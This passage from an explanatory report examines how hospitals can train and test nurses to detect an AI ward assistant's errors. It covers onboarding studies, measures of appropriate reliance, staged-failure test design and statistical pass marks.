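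The study measured whether nurses followed a documentation procedure, not whether they caught the system's errors. The auditors drew their sample from the log of alerts, so it could not have included a case like Tuesday's sepsis, which produced no alert. It might have included Friday's false alert, but the auditors counted an alert as implausible only if all the recorded vital signs were normal or the nurse's own note said that the output didn't fit the patient. Friday's record contained a low oxygen reading from a slipped probe, so a nurse who believed the alert could have passed the audit by completing the required records, including a note that she had verified the alert. The auditors worked from those records and could not see whether she had checked the probe.

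### How onboarding finds what to teach

An experienced trainer could write the onboarding for the ward assistant by hand, using known failures. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to generate the lessons from data. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group.

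For each past case, it needs the correct answer, the answer people give on their own, and whether they use the AI's answer when they can see it. In the main experiment, participants had to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Twenty-five people first did this without the AI and then with it, which showed the researchers people's habits before any onboarding.

The program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar scenes get similar numbers, and adds the AI's output to the list. A group is then a region around some typical case. A case with numbers *x* belongs to the group if

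‖*w* ∘ (*x* − *c*)‖ < *γ*,

where *c* is the centre of the group, *γ* is its radius, and *w* sets how much each number counts towards the distance. The algorithm tries different centres, radii and weights, and for each candidate group it considers two rules, "use the AI" and "ignore the AI". It looks for the group and rule with the largest gain,

*G* = errors with people's present habits − errors if they follow the rule.

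On the ward, for example, the data might include 40 alerts for patients with cold hands, whose finger probes often give poor readings. If nurses made 20 errors on these alerts with the assistant but would make only six by ignoring it, the rule "ignore the assistant" has a gain of 14. The algorithm also limits how small or large a group can be, and can require that the same rule is right for most of the group's members. After adding a group, it updates its estimate of people's habits and searches for the next group.

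A nurse couldn't interpret a group defined by a radius, so a language model describes it in words. The model reads captions of 15 cases inside the group and five outside, then drafts a description. The program finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises the description to account for both. In one example, the first description was of highways at night in various kinds of weather. After the program found an outside case that closely matched it, a busy city street at night, the model added that the highway was free of traffic.

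Each group becomes a lesson. The learner sees one case with the AI's answer and makes a decision. She then finds out whether she was right and whether the AI was right. Next, she reads the description of the group and the rule, sees how accurate people and the AI are on such cases, and can browse more examples. After the last lesson, she repeats the ones she got wrong.

### What onboarding achieved

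Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, which participants answered with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each group had about 50 members of the public. Everyone read a short card about the AI, which included its overall accuracy and its accuracy on some kinds of cases. Some also saw the rules as on-screen recommendations while they worked.

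| Share of answers that were correct | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, after reading the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding plus recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations on screen, no onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points, or about one more correct photograph in 20. The gain is only just statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.042). People who had only read the card, a short version of what a literacy course might say about an AI system's accuracy, did no better with the AI than without it. Person and AI together did no better than either alone until people had practised on examples.

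It is less clear whether the algorithm caused the improvement. Other participants had a simpler onboarding, in which an older method grouped the examples and the groups had no written descriptions. They scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than the card. But it wasn't significantly worse than their own method either, since the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. In a separate computer test, following rules from older methods gave error rates of about 19%, compared with 17.8% for the new one. When the researchers simulated people and AI systems with known weak spots, their algorithm was poor at finding those weak spots. It scored 0.02 for the road photographs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So practice with feedback on varied examples may matter more than how a trainer groups them.

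Onboarding made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, so "use the AI" was usually good advice and there was little else to learn. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which often indicated uncertainty by mentioning that the question lacked information, so users didn't need training to know when to doubt the answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* has since compared different kinds of explanation in radiology cases. Physicians found it easier to spot and correct the model's errors when it explained its reasoning, which suggests that some of what onboarding teaches could come from the assistant itself.

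MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reported that recommendations without onboarding made people perform worse. That was true only for the multiple-choice questions, where the drop was not significant after correction. In the traffic-light task, people with recommendations alone did slightly better than people with the card. The recommendations also told people how to handle a type of case, whereas the lights in the physicians' trial rated the particular recommendation.

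#### Learning a rule and using it

An earlier version of the method asked learners to write down the rule themselves. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* describes the experiment, in which people answered questions about a written passage and could hand a question to the AI without first seeing its answer. After each practice question, they saw two contrasting examples and wrote a lesson such as "This AI is not good at predicting flowers."

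About half of the learners wrote accurate lessons and later got 63% of questions right, while those who wrote inaccurate lessons got 54%. People who had no teaching but could see the AI's answers got 57%, so the teaching helped little on average. The gap between the two groups of learners doesn't prove that an accurate lesson helps, because people who can work out the rule may be better at the questions anyway. Because only about half of the learners worked out the right rule, Mozannar and colleagues later gave people the descriptions ready-made. But people can also fail to use a ready-made rule, since even the learners who wrote accurate lessons did not always follow them.

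### How people react to errors nobody explains

Without onboarding, users have to work out the pattern of errors from experience. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to errors they have seen. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had drawn from written requests. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, and the errors were in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

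Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the requests themselves. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. The price was random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

The average bid fell by only six cents, while the tool's value fell by 20, from 45 cents a try when it succeeds nine times in ten to 25 cents when it succeeds five times in ten. The comparison is rough, because some participants may have disliked the risk or doubted their own requests more than the tool. Still, the average bid was 18 cents below the tool's value after one error and only four cents below it after five, which suggests that people undervalue an AI that rarely fails.

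Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Yet in a questionnaire, participants' expectations of AI fell more after easy errors. This mismatch is a reason not to judge reliance by asking people about it. In an exploratory analysis, easy errors lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when there were five errors.

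The average bid can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so her average might not change. Anthis and colleagues suggest a further experiment that tells some participants the pattern, which would directly test the idea behind onboarding. Their existing result shows the risk of not explaining the pattern. A nurse who sees errors without learning what they have in common may use the assistant a little less for every patient, including those for whom it works well.

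### Onboarding when errors are rare

The AI in the traffic-light experiment was wrong on about one photograph in five, which gave the researchers many errors to learn from. The ward assistant is wrong in perhaps 1% of cases, and each kind of error is rarer still. In their computer tests, Mozannar and colleagues allowed no group smaller than 1% of the data. An algorithm with this setting couldn't isolate a rarer kind of error, but it could find a larger group that contains the errors, such as all patients with old breathing rates. But the assistant is right about most of those patients, so trusting it might still be the rule that produces the fewest errors.

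Counting every error equally is the problem here, because a missed sepsis does far more harm than an unnecessary walk to the bedside. A hospital could give missed deteriorations more weight when it calculates the gain. It could also add known failures from incident reports or the staged cases it uses for failure practice. It would also need records of patients who deteriorated without an alert, because a log of alerts doesn't include them.

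The rules also need changing. Mozannar and colleagues considered only "use the AI" and "ignore the AI", and left a third option, working out the answer together with the AI, for later research. Two options may be enough for a blurred photograph. But a nurse who had learned to ignore low oxygen alerts for patients with cold hands would eventually ignore a real one. She should be taught to warm the hand or move the probe, then read the level again.

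## What should be measured to find out whether training worked?

Suppose every nurse on the ward has finished an onboarding course that taught them to move a slipped probe or warm a cold hand before dismissing a low oxygen alert. The hospital wants to know whether the course worked. Attendance and the nurses' ratings of the course are the easiest things to measure, but neither measures patient care.

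Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor, sorted the evidence about training courses into four levels in the 1950s, and evaluators still use them. The lowest level, *reaction*, is what learners think of the course, and attendance records don't show even that. *Learning* is what they know or can do by the end, and *behaviour* is what they do differently back at work. *Results* are what changes for the organisation, which in a hospital mainly means changes for its patients.

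Evaluations of AI courses for health workers mostly measure learners' reactions or what they learned. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* reviews 27 studies, 19 of which reported learners' reactions. *Curriculum Frameworks and Educational Programs in AI for Medical Students* found evaluation results in only six of 19 papers. Two of the six measured reactions alone, four measured learning, and none measured behaviour or effects on patients. One course received a satisfaction score of 4.4 out of 5, from 13 people.

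### From satisfaction to patient outcomes

High ratings from trainees don't show that training worked. A nurse can enjoy a course that never showed her a failure, and might even prefer it, because missing a simulated case of sepsis in front of an instructor is unpleasant. People also give high ratings to be polite. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues ran an experiment with a cockpit assistant in which every pilot in one group failed the first test flight. A few of those pilots still rated their assistant 3 or 4 out of 5, partly because they didn't want to offend the researchers.

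A nurse has to be fairly confident to overrule a machine, so confidence seems more relevant, but people can be badly wrong about how an AI tool affects their own work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A course without failures could easily make nurses more confident, since everything they tried would have worked.

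Questionnaires about trust have a different weakness, in that they don't measure whether people follow the AI only when it is right. A nurse who follows every alert, right or wrong, would report high reliance and agree with the AI often. This problem would remain even if the ratings predicted behavior perfectly, and in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) the link was moderate. People who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI.

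A quiz is better than a questionnaire, since it can reveal that a nurse doesn't know where the assistant gets its breathing rates. But a question about how old those rates are also reminds her to think about their age, and she may get no such reminder on the ward.

Kirkpatrick's second level, learning, also covers both quizzes and much stronger tests. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* sorts the outcomes of training trials by level, counting clinical and practical skills as learning and reserving "behaviour" for real practice. By this rule, a nurse who answers 20 questions correctly and a nurse who catches a staged case of sepsis in a simulator have both reached level 2. For rare failures, a measure's level therefore matters less than whether users had to notice something that nobody pointed out to them.

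Evaluators don't always observe behaviour to measure the third level, although that level sounds like what the hospital needs. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* describes a 56-hour course for hospital staff and evaluates it up to level 3 with surveys before and after. It describes that level in terms of "behavioral transfer intentions", meaning what people plan to do. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nurses' AI literacy, suggests a measure closer to work on the ward, which is the percentage of AI recommendations that someone has independently verified against guidelines and patient data, with a record of the check. This measure has the same two weaknesses as the Romanian audit, since it relies on the nurses' own records and leaves out missing alerts.

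Patient outcomes matter most, but they respond slowly and have many causes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deteriorating patients a year, and the number of deteriorations that go unnoticed falls from five to four in the year after the course. Chance alone would typically change a count that small by about two from year to year. A software update or a mild winter could also explain the fall.

The best evidence a hospital can collect in a reasonable time comes from staged failures in a realistic simulation. The hospital can later check ward records to see whether nurses still do what they did in the simulator.

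### What to record during a staged failure

An instructor could stage both the ward assistant's errors, the missing sepsis alert for bed 4 and the slipped probe in bed 7, and note whether the nurse coped. Five measures more precise than this would help explain why she did or didn't.

*Evidence checked* is the share of the information needed to verify an output that the user looks at before acting. For the oxygen alert, that information might be the patient's appearance, the probe, a second reading and the note about her lung disease. A nurse who looks at three of these four items would score 75%. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis, so this measure helps to explain a miss but can't replace a record of whether one occurred. Checking also takes time from other work, so 100% isn't always the right target.

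*First-failure detection* is whether the user notices a kind of failure the first time she meets it. Each nurse has only one first failure of each kind, so the result describes a group of nurses better than any one of them. The instructors also have to decide beforehand what counts as noticing. If a nurse finds the sepsis only because she was due at bed 4, the patient is safe, but the nurse hasn't shown that she can do without the alert.

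*Time to take over* runs from the moment the user could have noticed the problem to her first useful action. It can mislead when some people never act. Suppose eight of ten nurses from one course act on the sepsis, after six minutes on average, and four of ten from another course act on it, after four minutes on average. The second course looks faster only because its average leaves out the six nurses who never acted. A safer measure is the share of nurses who act within a limit, such as ten minutes.

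*Quality of recovery* is how well the user corrects the problem. In bed 7, that takes more than moving the probe. Assessors can score recovery against a list of necessary steps drawn up in advance, ideally without knowing which course the nurse took.

*Unaided performance* is how well the user does the same kind of task without an assistant. It shows whether she has the skill to take over. It also provides a baseline for judging the assistant's effect. If a nurse would have missed a case of sepsis on her own, she didn't miss it because the assistant failed to flag it.

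A course could improve the first three measures just by making nurses suspicious of everything the assistant does, so the test also has to record what nurses do when the assistant is right.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. The user answers first, then sees the assistant's answer, and then makes a final decision. When one answer is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes, depending on which answer was right and which one the user chose.

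| User's first answer | Assistant's answer | What the user does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise these outcomes. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she keeps a right answer against wrong advice:

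correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

*Relative AI reliance* is the share in which she gives up a wrong answer for right advice:

correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance).

Someone who always sided with whoever was right would score 1 on both.

Cases in which the user and the assistant agree from the start don't count towards either ratio, because they don't show how much the user relies on the assistant. If a nurse already thinks a patient needs more oxygen and the assistant suggests it, she will turn up the oxygen whether she trusts the assistant completely or never reads its suggestions. These cases still belong in any measure of joint performance, because it matters to the patient if both are wrong.

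Leaving out the cases that the person and the assistant both get right or both get wrong makes a test much smaller. Suppose a nurse on her own is right in 80 of 100 cases, the assistant is right in 90, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in two. That leaves 26 cases for measuring her reliance on the assistant, and she is right and the assistant wrong in only eight of them.

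Many studies use cruder measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure shows whether people could tell good advice from bad. About half of the 22 used an older scheme that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already reached the same wrong answer alone.

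The two ratios can move in opposite directions, so a test has to report both. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to decide from a list of symptoms whether someone had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person used two versions of an AI tool. Both were wrong in half of the cases, but one had learned from mostly dengue cases and diagnosed dengue far too often. With this version, people kept their right answers against wrong advice more often (an average of 0.75, compared with 0.58), but they rarely accepted right advice when they were wrong themselves (0.12, compared with 0.55). An evaluator who looked only at resistance to wrong advice would conclude that people had handled the biased tool better. They had more probably noticed that it was odd and started disregarding its advice, and a course that taught only distrust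 would produce the same pattern.

A combined score can also hide a lack of progress. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). Such an improvement would be of little help to a nurse whose main job is to catch errors.

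Asking for the user's own answer first has its own drawbacks, although 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did it. A nurse who has written down her own answer has already examined the patient, which she might not do on a busy night with an alert flashing. The test may therefore make her look more careful than she is. The method also doesn't suit cases where the assistant fails to raise an alert, because there is no advice to reveal after her first answer. Testers can avoid both problems by giving the same case to other nurses who have no assistant, and comparing the two groups. The comparison shows how much the assistant's error worsened the group's decisions, though not what any individual nurse would have decided alone.

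### Counting errors by the harm they do

After recording the right outcomes, evaluators still have to decide how to add them up. Suppose two groups of nurses each see 100 recommendations, 90 right and ten wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision here, although in practice the nurse would still have to find the right response.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 88 | 75 |
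| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 3 | 9 |
| Correct decisions | 91 | 84 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 7 | 1 |
| Cost, if following a wrong one costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 72 | 25 |

Group A's training looks better on two common measures. The group makes more correct decisions, and the 95 recommendations it accepts are closer to the assistant's 90% reliability than group B's 76. But if following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, group A's errors do 72 units of harm (7 × 10 + 2) and group B's do 25 (1 × 10 + 15).

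The factor of ten is an assumption, and the hospital would have to choose its own. If the factor is *k*, group A's weighted errors add up to 7*k* + 2 and group B's to *k* + 15, so group B does better whenever *k* is above about 2.2. Doctors and nurses can therefore agree that group B did better in this test even if they disagree about whether a wrong recommendation is five or 20 times as harmful.

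The ranking also depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong, and tests contain far more errors than real work does. Suppose only 1% are wrong on the ward, and the nurses respond as they did in the test. Out of 1,000 recommendations, group A would follow seven wrong ones and reject 22 right ones, for a weighted total of 92. Group B would follow one wrong one and reject 165 right ones, for a total of 175. Group A now does better, and group B would do better only if *k* were above about 24. The hospital should therefore report separately how often nurses follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, and weight the two rates by the error rate on its own wards. It can then recalculate the total when the assistant improves.

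### Nursing students with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have built Joint Activity Testing around the idea that averages hide failures. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the method as measuring how well people and machine perform together as the challenge increases, and plotting the result to show where performance collapses. The page advertises the method for licensing and promises predictions "beyond test conditions", which seems optimistic. New kinds of failure differ from old ones in more than difficulty, and the Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms did no better with a wrong diagnosis.

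The researchers' largest experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to their AI Frontiers essay, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each judged ten past intensive care cases. They worked with no AI help, with a prediction of the patient's percentage chance of soon needing emergency care, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. All of them could see the patient's vital signs and lab results, so they could have found the evidence against a misleading prediction.

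Participants rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale up to 10, without making a diagnosis. They did well if they were more concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when they had the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse when they had the most misleading ones.

Performance can drop by more than 100% if it is measured as the gap between two ratings. Suppose that, without AI, a nurse rates her concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4. A 100% drop means she no longer distinguishes the two groups, and a 120% drop turns the gap into −0.8, which means she is more worried about the patients who are fine.

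The AI did worst on cases that nurses without AI found easy. Separate tests of the AI and the nurses would have revealed the AI's weak spots and suggested that the nurses could make up for them. But when the nurses worked with the AI, its misleading predictions cancelled their advantage. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was right, and the researchers don't think laziness explains the result.

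Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says this was because the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The notes might have helped more if the prediction had been displayed less prominently, so this result isn't strong evidence against explanations in general.

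The experiment is good evidence that an average can mislead. At the midpoints of the measured ranges, the best predictions improved performance by 60% and the worst reduced it by 108%. If 95% of predictions were of the best kind and 5% of the worst, average performance would still rise by about 52%. A hospital that looked only at that average would not know that its nurses did worse than chance on one patient in 20.

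The experiment provides much less evidence about training. Its four conditions differed in the help that participants received from the AI, not in what they had been taught about it. Like the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, it therefore can't show what a course achieves, even though the university's article opens by saying that "a brief worker training" is not enough to make AI safe. The researchers say in their essay that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from AI errors. This is a reason not to use either as a substitute for a test, although 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle much about experience. Rating a written case also differs from looking after a patient, whom a worried nurse can go and see.

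### Pilots with a language model in the cockpit

Arnold and colleagues tested 23 volunteer pilots in a flight simulator on two take-offs modelled on real accidents. The simulator was set to a hot day at the high mountain airport in Telluride, Colorado. Eleven pilots could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model now several generations old, which could draw on aircraft manuals and other flying material. The others had LISA, a system that compares the state of the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

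On the first flight, the engine had partly failed. The only clue was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The pilots should have abandoned the take-off, but none of those with the language model did, compared with 80% of those with LISA. The second flight required an unusual flap setting and a take-off away from the mountains, despite the wind. All the pilots with LISA climbed to safety, but only four of the 11 with the language model did.

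The researchers say that the language model led directly to two crashes, but those two pilots might have crashed without it. Nine of the 11 pilots had given up on the model by the second flight and asked it nothing, and five of those nine crashed. The other two asked it about the flaps, received a wrong answer and crashed. At the nine pilots' crash rate, two pilots would both crash about three times in ten without any bad advice. The wrong answer also matched what most pilots already believed, so these two might have chosen the same setting anyway.

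A comparison group of pilots with no assistant would have helped to show whether having the language model was worse than having nothing. Arnold and colleagues had a good reason for giving everyone an assistant, which was to keep the pilots from knowing which system was the new one. But the result shows only that LISA did far better than the language model. The first flight raises the same problem, because a pilot who missed the low engine speed might have missed it without an assistant too.

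The experiment also shows why testers should record whether people consult an optional assistant. If nurses do well in a test with bad advice, a hospital that has paid for the assistant would want to know whether they recognised the advice as bad or stopped reading it.

### A test for the ward

The ward's test should give different nurses the same simulated patient but different help. For example, the patient could be a man who is developing sepsis.

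| Assistant's output | What happens | What the test reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | The nurse has only the patient and his record | How hard the case is without help |
| Good | An alert comes early and suggests calling a doctor | Whether she accepts good advice, and how quickly |
| Mediocre | The alert comes late, or rates the risk as moderate | Whether she keeps looking for herself |
| Poor | No alert comes, because the breathing rate is old | Whether she notices without a prompt |

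Mediocre output should have its own row because a good assistant may produce it more often than outright errors, and because a nurse can't simply accept or reject it. When a risk score is moderate, for example, she should go to the bedside and check the patient.

A nurse's first judgment of a patient would influence her second, so each nurse sees each patient in only one version. With eight patients, she can see two in each of the four versions, and the testers rotate the versions so that every patient appears equally often in each across the group. Some of the eight patients should be well, and for them the poor output should be a false alert. The nurse should look after several patients at once, as she does at night.

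A quarter of those cases would contain a serious error, which would soon make anyone suspicious. The testers should therefore add a run of ordinary patients for whom the assistant is right, and place the first poor output after it. They should analyse that first failure separately and vary its kind from nurse to nurse, including at least one kind that the course did not cover. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against just patching each failure found in a test, because every test misses some. Likewise, if a hospital adds each missed case to the course and then repeats the same test, the test will mostly measure the nurses' memory.

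The harm from a poor output is the difference between two rows of the table. If 80% of nurses catch the sepsis with no assistant and 50% catch it when the assistant is silent, its silence lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. If 50% catch it either way, the case itself is difficult, and teaching nurses more about the assistant won't help much. They may need to learn more about sepsis, or the ward may need more nurses.

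To find out whether the course made a difference, the hospital also has to test nurses who haven't taken it. It could draw lots to decide who takes the course first, and test everyone before the second group starts. To judge whether the nurses are sufficiently trained, it doesn't need this comparison, but it does need enough cases and a defensible pass mark.

Suppose the untrained nurses get the results above, catching 80% of sepsis cases without the assistant and 50% when it is silent, and the trained nurses catch 85% and 75%. The gap between the two conditions has fallen from 30 points to ten, so the course has probably taught nurses to look for sepsis themselves. If the trained nurses had instead caught 95% and 65%, they would be catching more sepsis in both conditions, but the gap would still be 30 points. They would have become better at recognising sepsis but no less dependent on the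 alert.

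## How much test evidence is enough, and where should the pass mark lie?

Whether it is enough for trained nurses to catch 75% of the sepsis cases the assistant misses depends on how often the assistant makes a dangerous mistake and how much harm the hospital will accept.

### Working back from the harm

Suppose the ward assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 1% are wrong. A fifth of the wrong ones would seriously harm a patient if a nurse followed them, which makes 20 dangerous recommendations a year. If the hospital accepts one serious harm a year, nurses may follow only one of the 20, so they may miss at most 5%. In general, the highest tolerable miss rate is

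*H* ÷ (*N* × *e* × *s*),

where *H* is the number of harms the hospital accepts in a year, *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *s* is the share of wrong ones that would do serious harm. Missing alerts need a separate calculation, because they aren't among the 10,000 recommendations.

The hospital can count *N*, but it has to estimate *e*, and will probably underestimate it if it relies on the errors that staff report. If the true error rate is 2%, the pass mark falls to 2.5%. Clinicians have to judge *s*. Choosing *H* isn't a statistical question, and patients have at least as much reason as managers to want a say in it.

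One harm a year is also only an average, so a year of ordinary work is a poor check on whether nurses meet the mark. Nurses who exactly meet it would still see two or more harms in about one year in four, and nurses who miss 10%, twice what the hospital accepts, would see none in about one year in seven.

### How many failures to stage

Nurses who miss one in ten failures would still catch all 20 staged failures in a test about 12% of the time. The test needs to be long enough that a group at the 5% limit would be unlikely to pass. If the cases are independent, a group that misses a share *p* of failures has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n*, by the formula used earlier for practice cases.

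If the nurses catch all 59 cases in a test, the hospital can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below 5%, in the sense that a group with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass less than one time in 20. A test needs at least 59 cases to support this conclusion. Showing a miss rate below 10% with the same confidence takes 29 cases without a miss.

Allowing one miss gives a weak group another way to pass, so the test has to be longer. The chance of at most one miss is

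(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹,

and with *p* at 5% it first drops below 5% at 93 cases.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for tests without a miss. If nobody misses any of *n* failures, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this rule, a 5% limit requires 60 cases and a 10% limit requires 30, almost the same as the exact answers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect.

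Nuclear engineers also use the number 59. They run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs, and if every result stays within a safety limit, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes do. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) gives 459 as the number of runs needed for 99% confidence about at least 99% of outcomes. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced the formula behind these numbers to the field in the early 1990s. Engineers can apply the formula to the second-largest result instead of the largest, which corresponds to allowing one miss.

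These tests are good at keeping weak groups out, but they also fail many groups that are good enough.

| Failures staged | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 5% | If it is 2% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 55% | 87% |

Nurses who miss only 2% of failures are well within the 5% limit, yet they would fail the shortest test about 70% of the time. A hospital that can run 124 cases should therefore prefer the longer test. It also has to choose the length in advance. If it plans 59 cases but extends the test to 93 after one miss, a group at the 5% limit has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

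Results can also change when someone repeats the test. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* criticises the nuclear method because a second set of runs can easily produce a worse limit than the first. Likewise, nurses on the ward with a 2% miss rate who pass the 59-case test would probably fail it the next time.

### Why real tests prove less

The calculation assumes 59 independent cases. Since each nurse has only one first failure of a given kind, the hospital needs 59 nurses. If the ward has 30 nurses and they all catch the failure, the hospital has shown only that the miss rate is below about 10%. It could pool results with other hospitals that use the same assistant and course, if their nurses and wards are similar enough.

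Even then, the result describes only the group as a whole. Suppose one nurse in 25 misses every failure and the others miss none. The group's miss rate is 4%, which is within the limit, but that nurse's patients have no protection. Certifying a nurse individually would require testing her on 59 failures. If one in ten simulated patients involves a failure, that means 590 patients, or about 49 hours at five minutes each, and the failures would stop surprising her long before the end.

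The hospital could test each nurse on several failures. Twelve nurses with five failures each would produce 60 results, but these would contain less information than 60 results from different people, because a nurse who misses one failure is more likely to miss the others. The hospital would be overconfident if it treated the 60 results from the twelve nurses as independent.

Mixing kinds of failure in one test also weakens the evidence about each kind. If the test has about 12 failures of each of five kinds, and the nurses catch every one, the hospital can be 95% confident only that they miss less than about 22% of any given kind. To lower that limit to 5%, the test would need 59 failures of each kind, or 295 in total, and the nurses would again have to catch every one. The test also gives no evidence about kinds of failure that nobody thought to include.

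People who know they are taking a test are also more alert than people at work. If nurses miss failures half as often in the simulator as on the ward, meeting a 5% limit on the ward means showing a miss rate below 2.5% in the simulator, which takes 119 cases without a miss. The factor of two is a guess, and a hospital would have to compare simulated and real shifts to get a better estimate. Staged failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, because an instructor who invents a failure tends to give it a clear clue. Replaying the assistant's real failures would help, though the hospital would have only those that somebody eventually noticed.

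The calculated confidence level accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn, so none of these problems affects it. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied for how long. A hospital with no misses in 59 cases has a good answer about the number of cases, but it still has to explain how closely those cases resembled a night on the ward.

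### How professions choose a pass mark

Most professional tests set their pass marks by expert judgement rather than deriving them from a tolerable number of harms. In the *Angoff method*, judges estimate how likely a minimally competent candidate is to get each test item right. Judges who find this difficult can imagine 100 borderline students and estimate how many would succeed, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes. The average of the estimates becomes the pass mark.

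The method is reasonably consistent. *Standard setting* found good agreement between judges, and moderate agreement when they repeated the exercise. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels of judges and compared their pass marks with a correct one built into the simulation. For longer tests, having more than 15 to 20 judges added little precision, while tests with ten items or fewer benefited from up to 30. A ward test with a handful of staged failures is short, so it would need a large panel. Shulruf and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that keeping the error within one test item takes at least 87 judges. Outside a simulation, there is no correct pass mark to compare with, and a panel can agree on one that is too low.

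The choice of method can change the pass mark a great deal. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, applied four methods to a test in which physical therapy students help a patient move in bed. The Angoff method gave a pass mark of 67.8%. The Borderline Group method, which uses the average score of students whom assessors rate as borderline overall, gave 86.1%. Among 92 earlier students, one would have failed under the Angoff mark and 36 under the Borderline Group mark.

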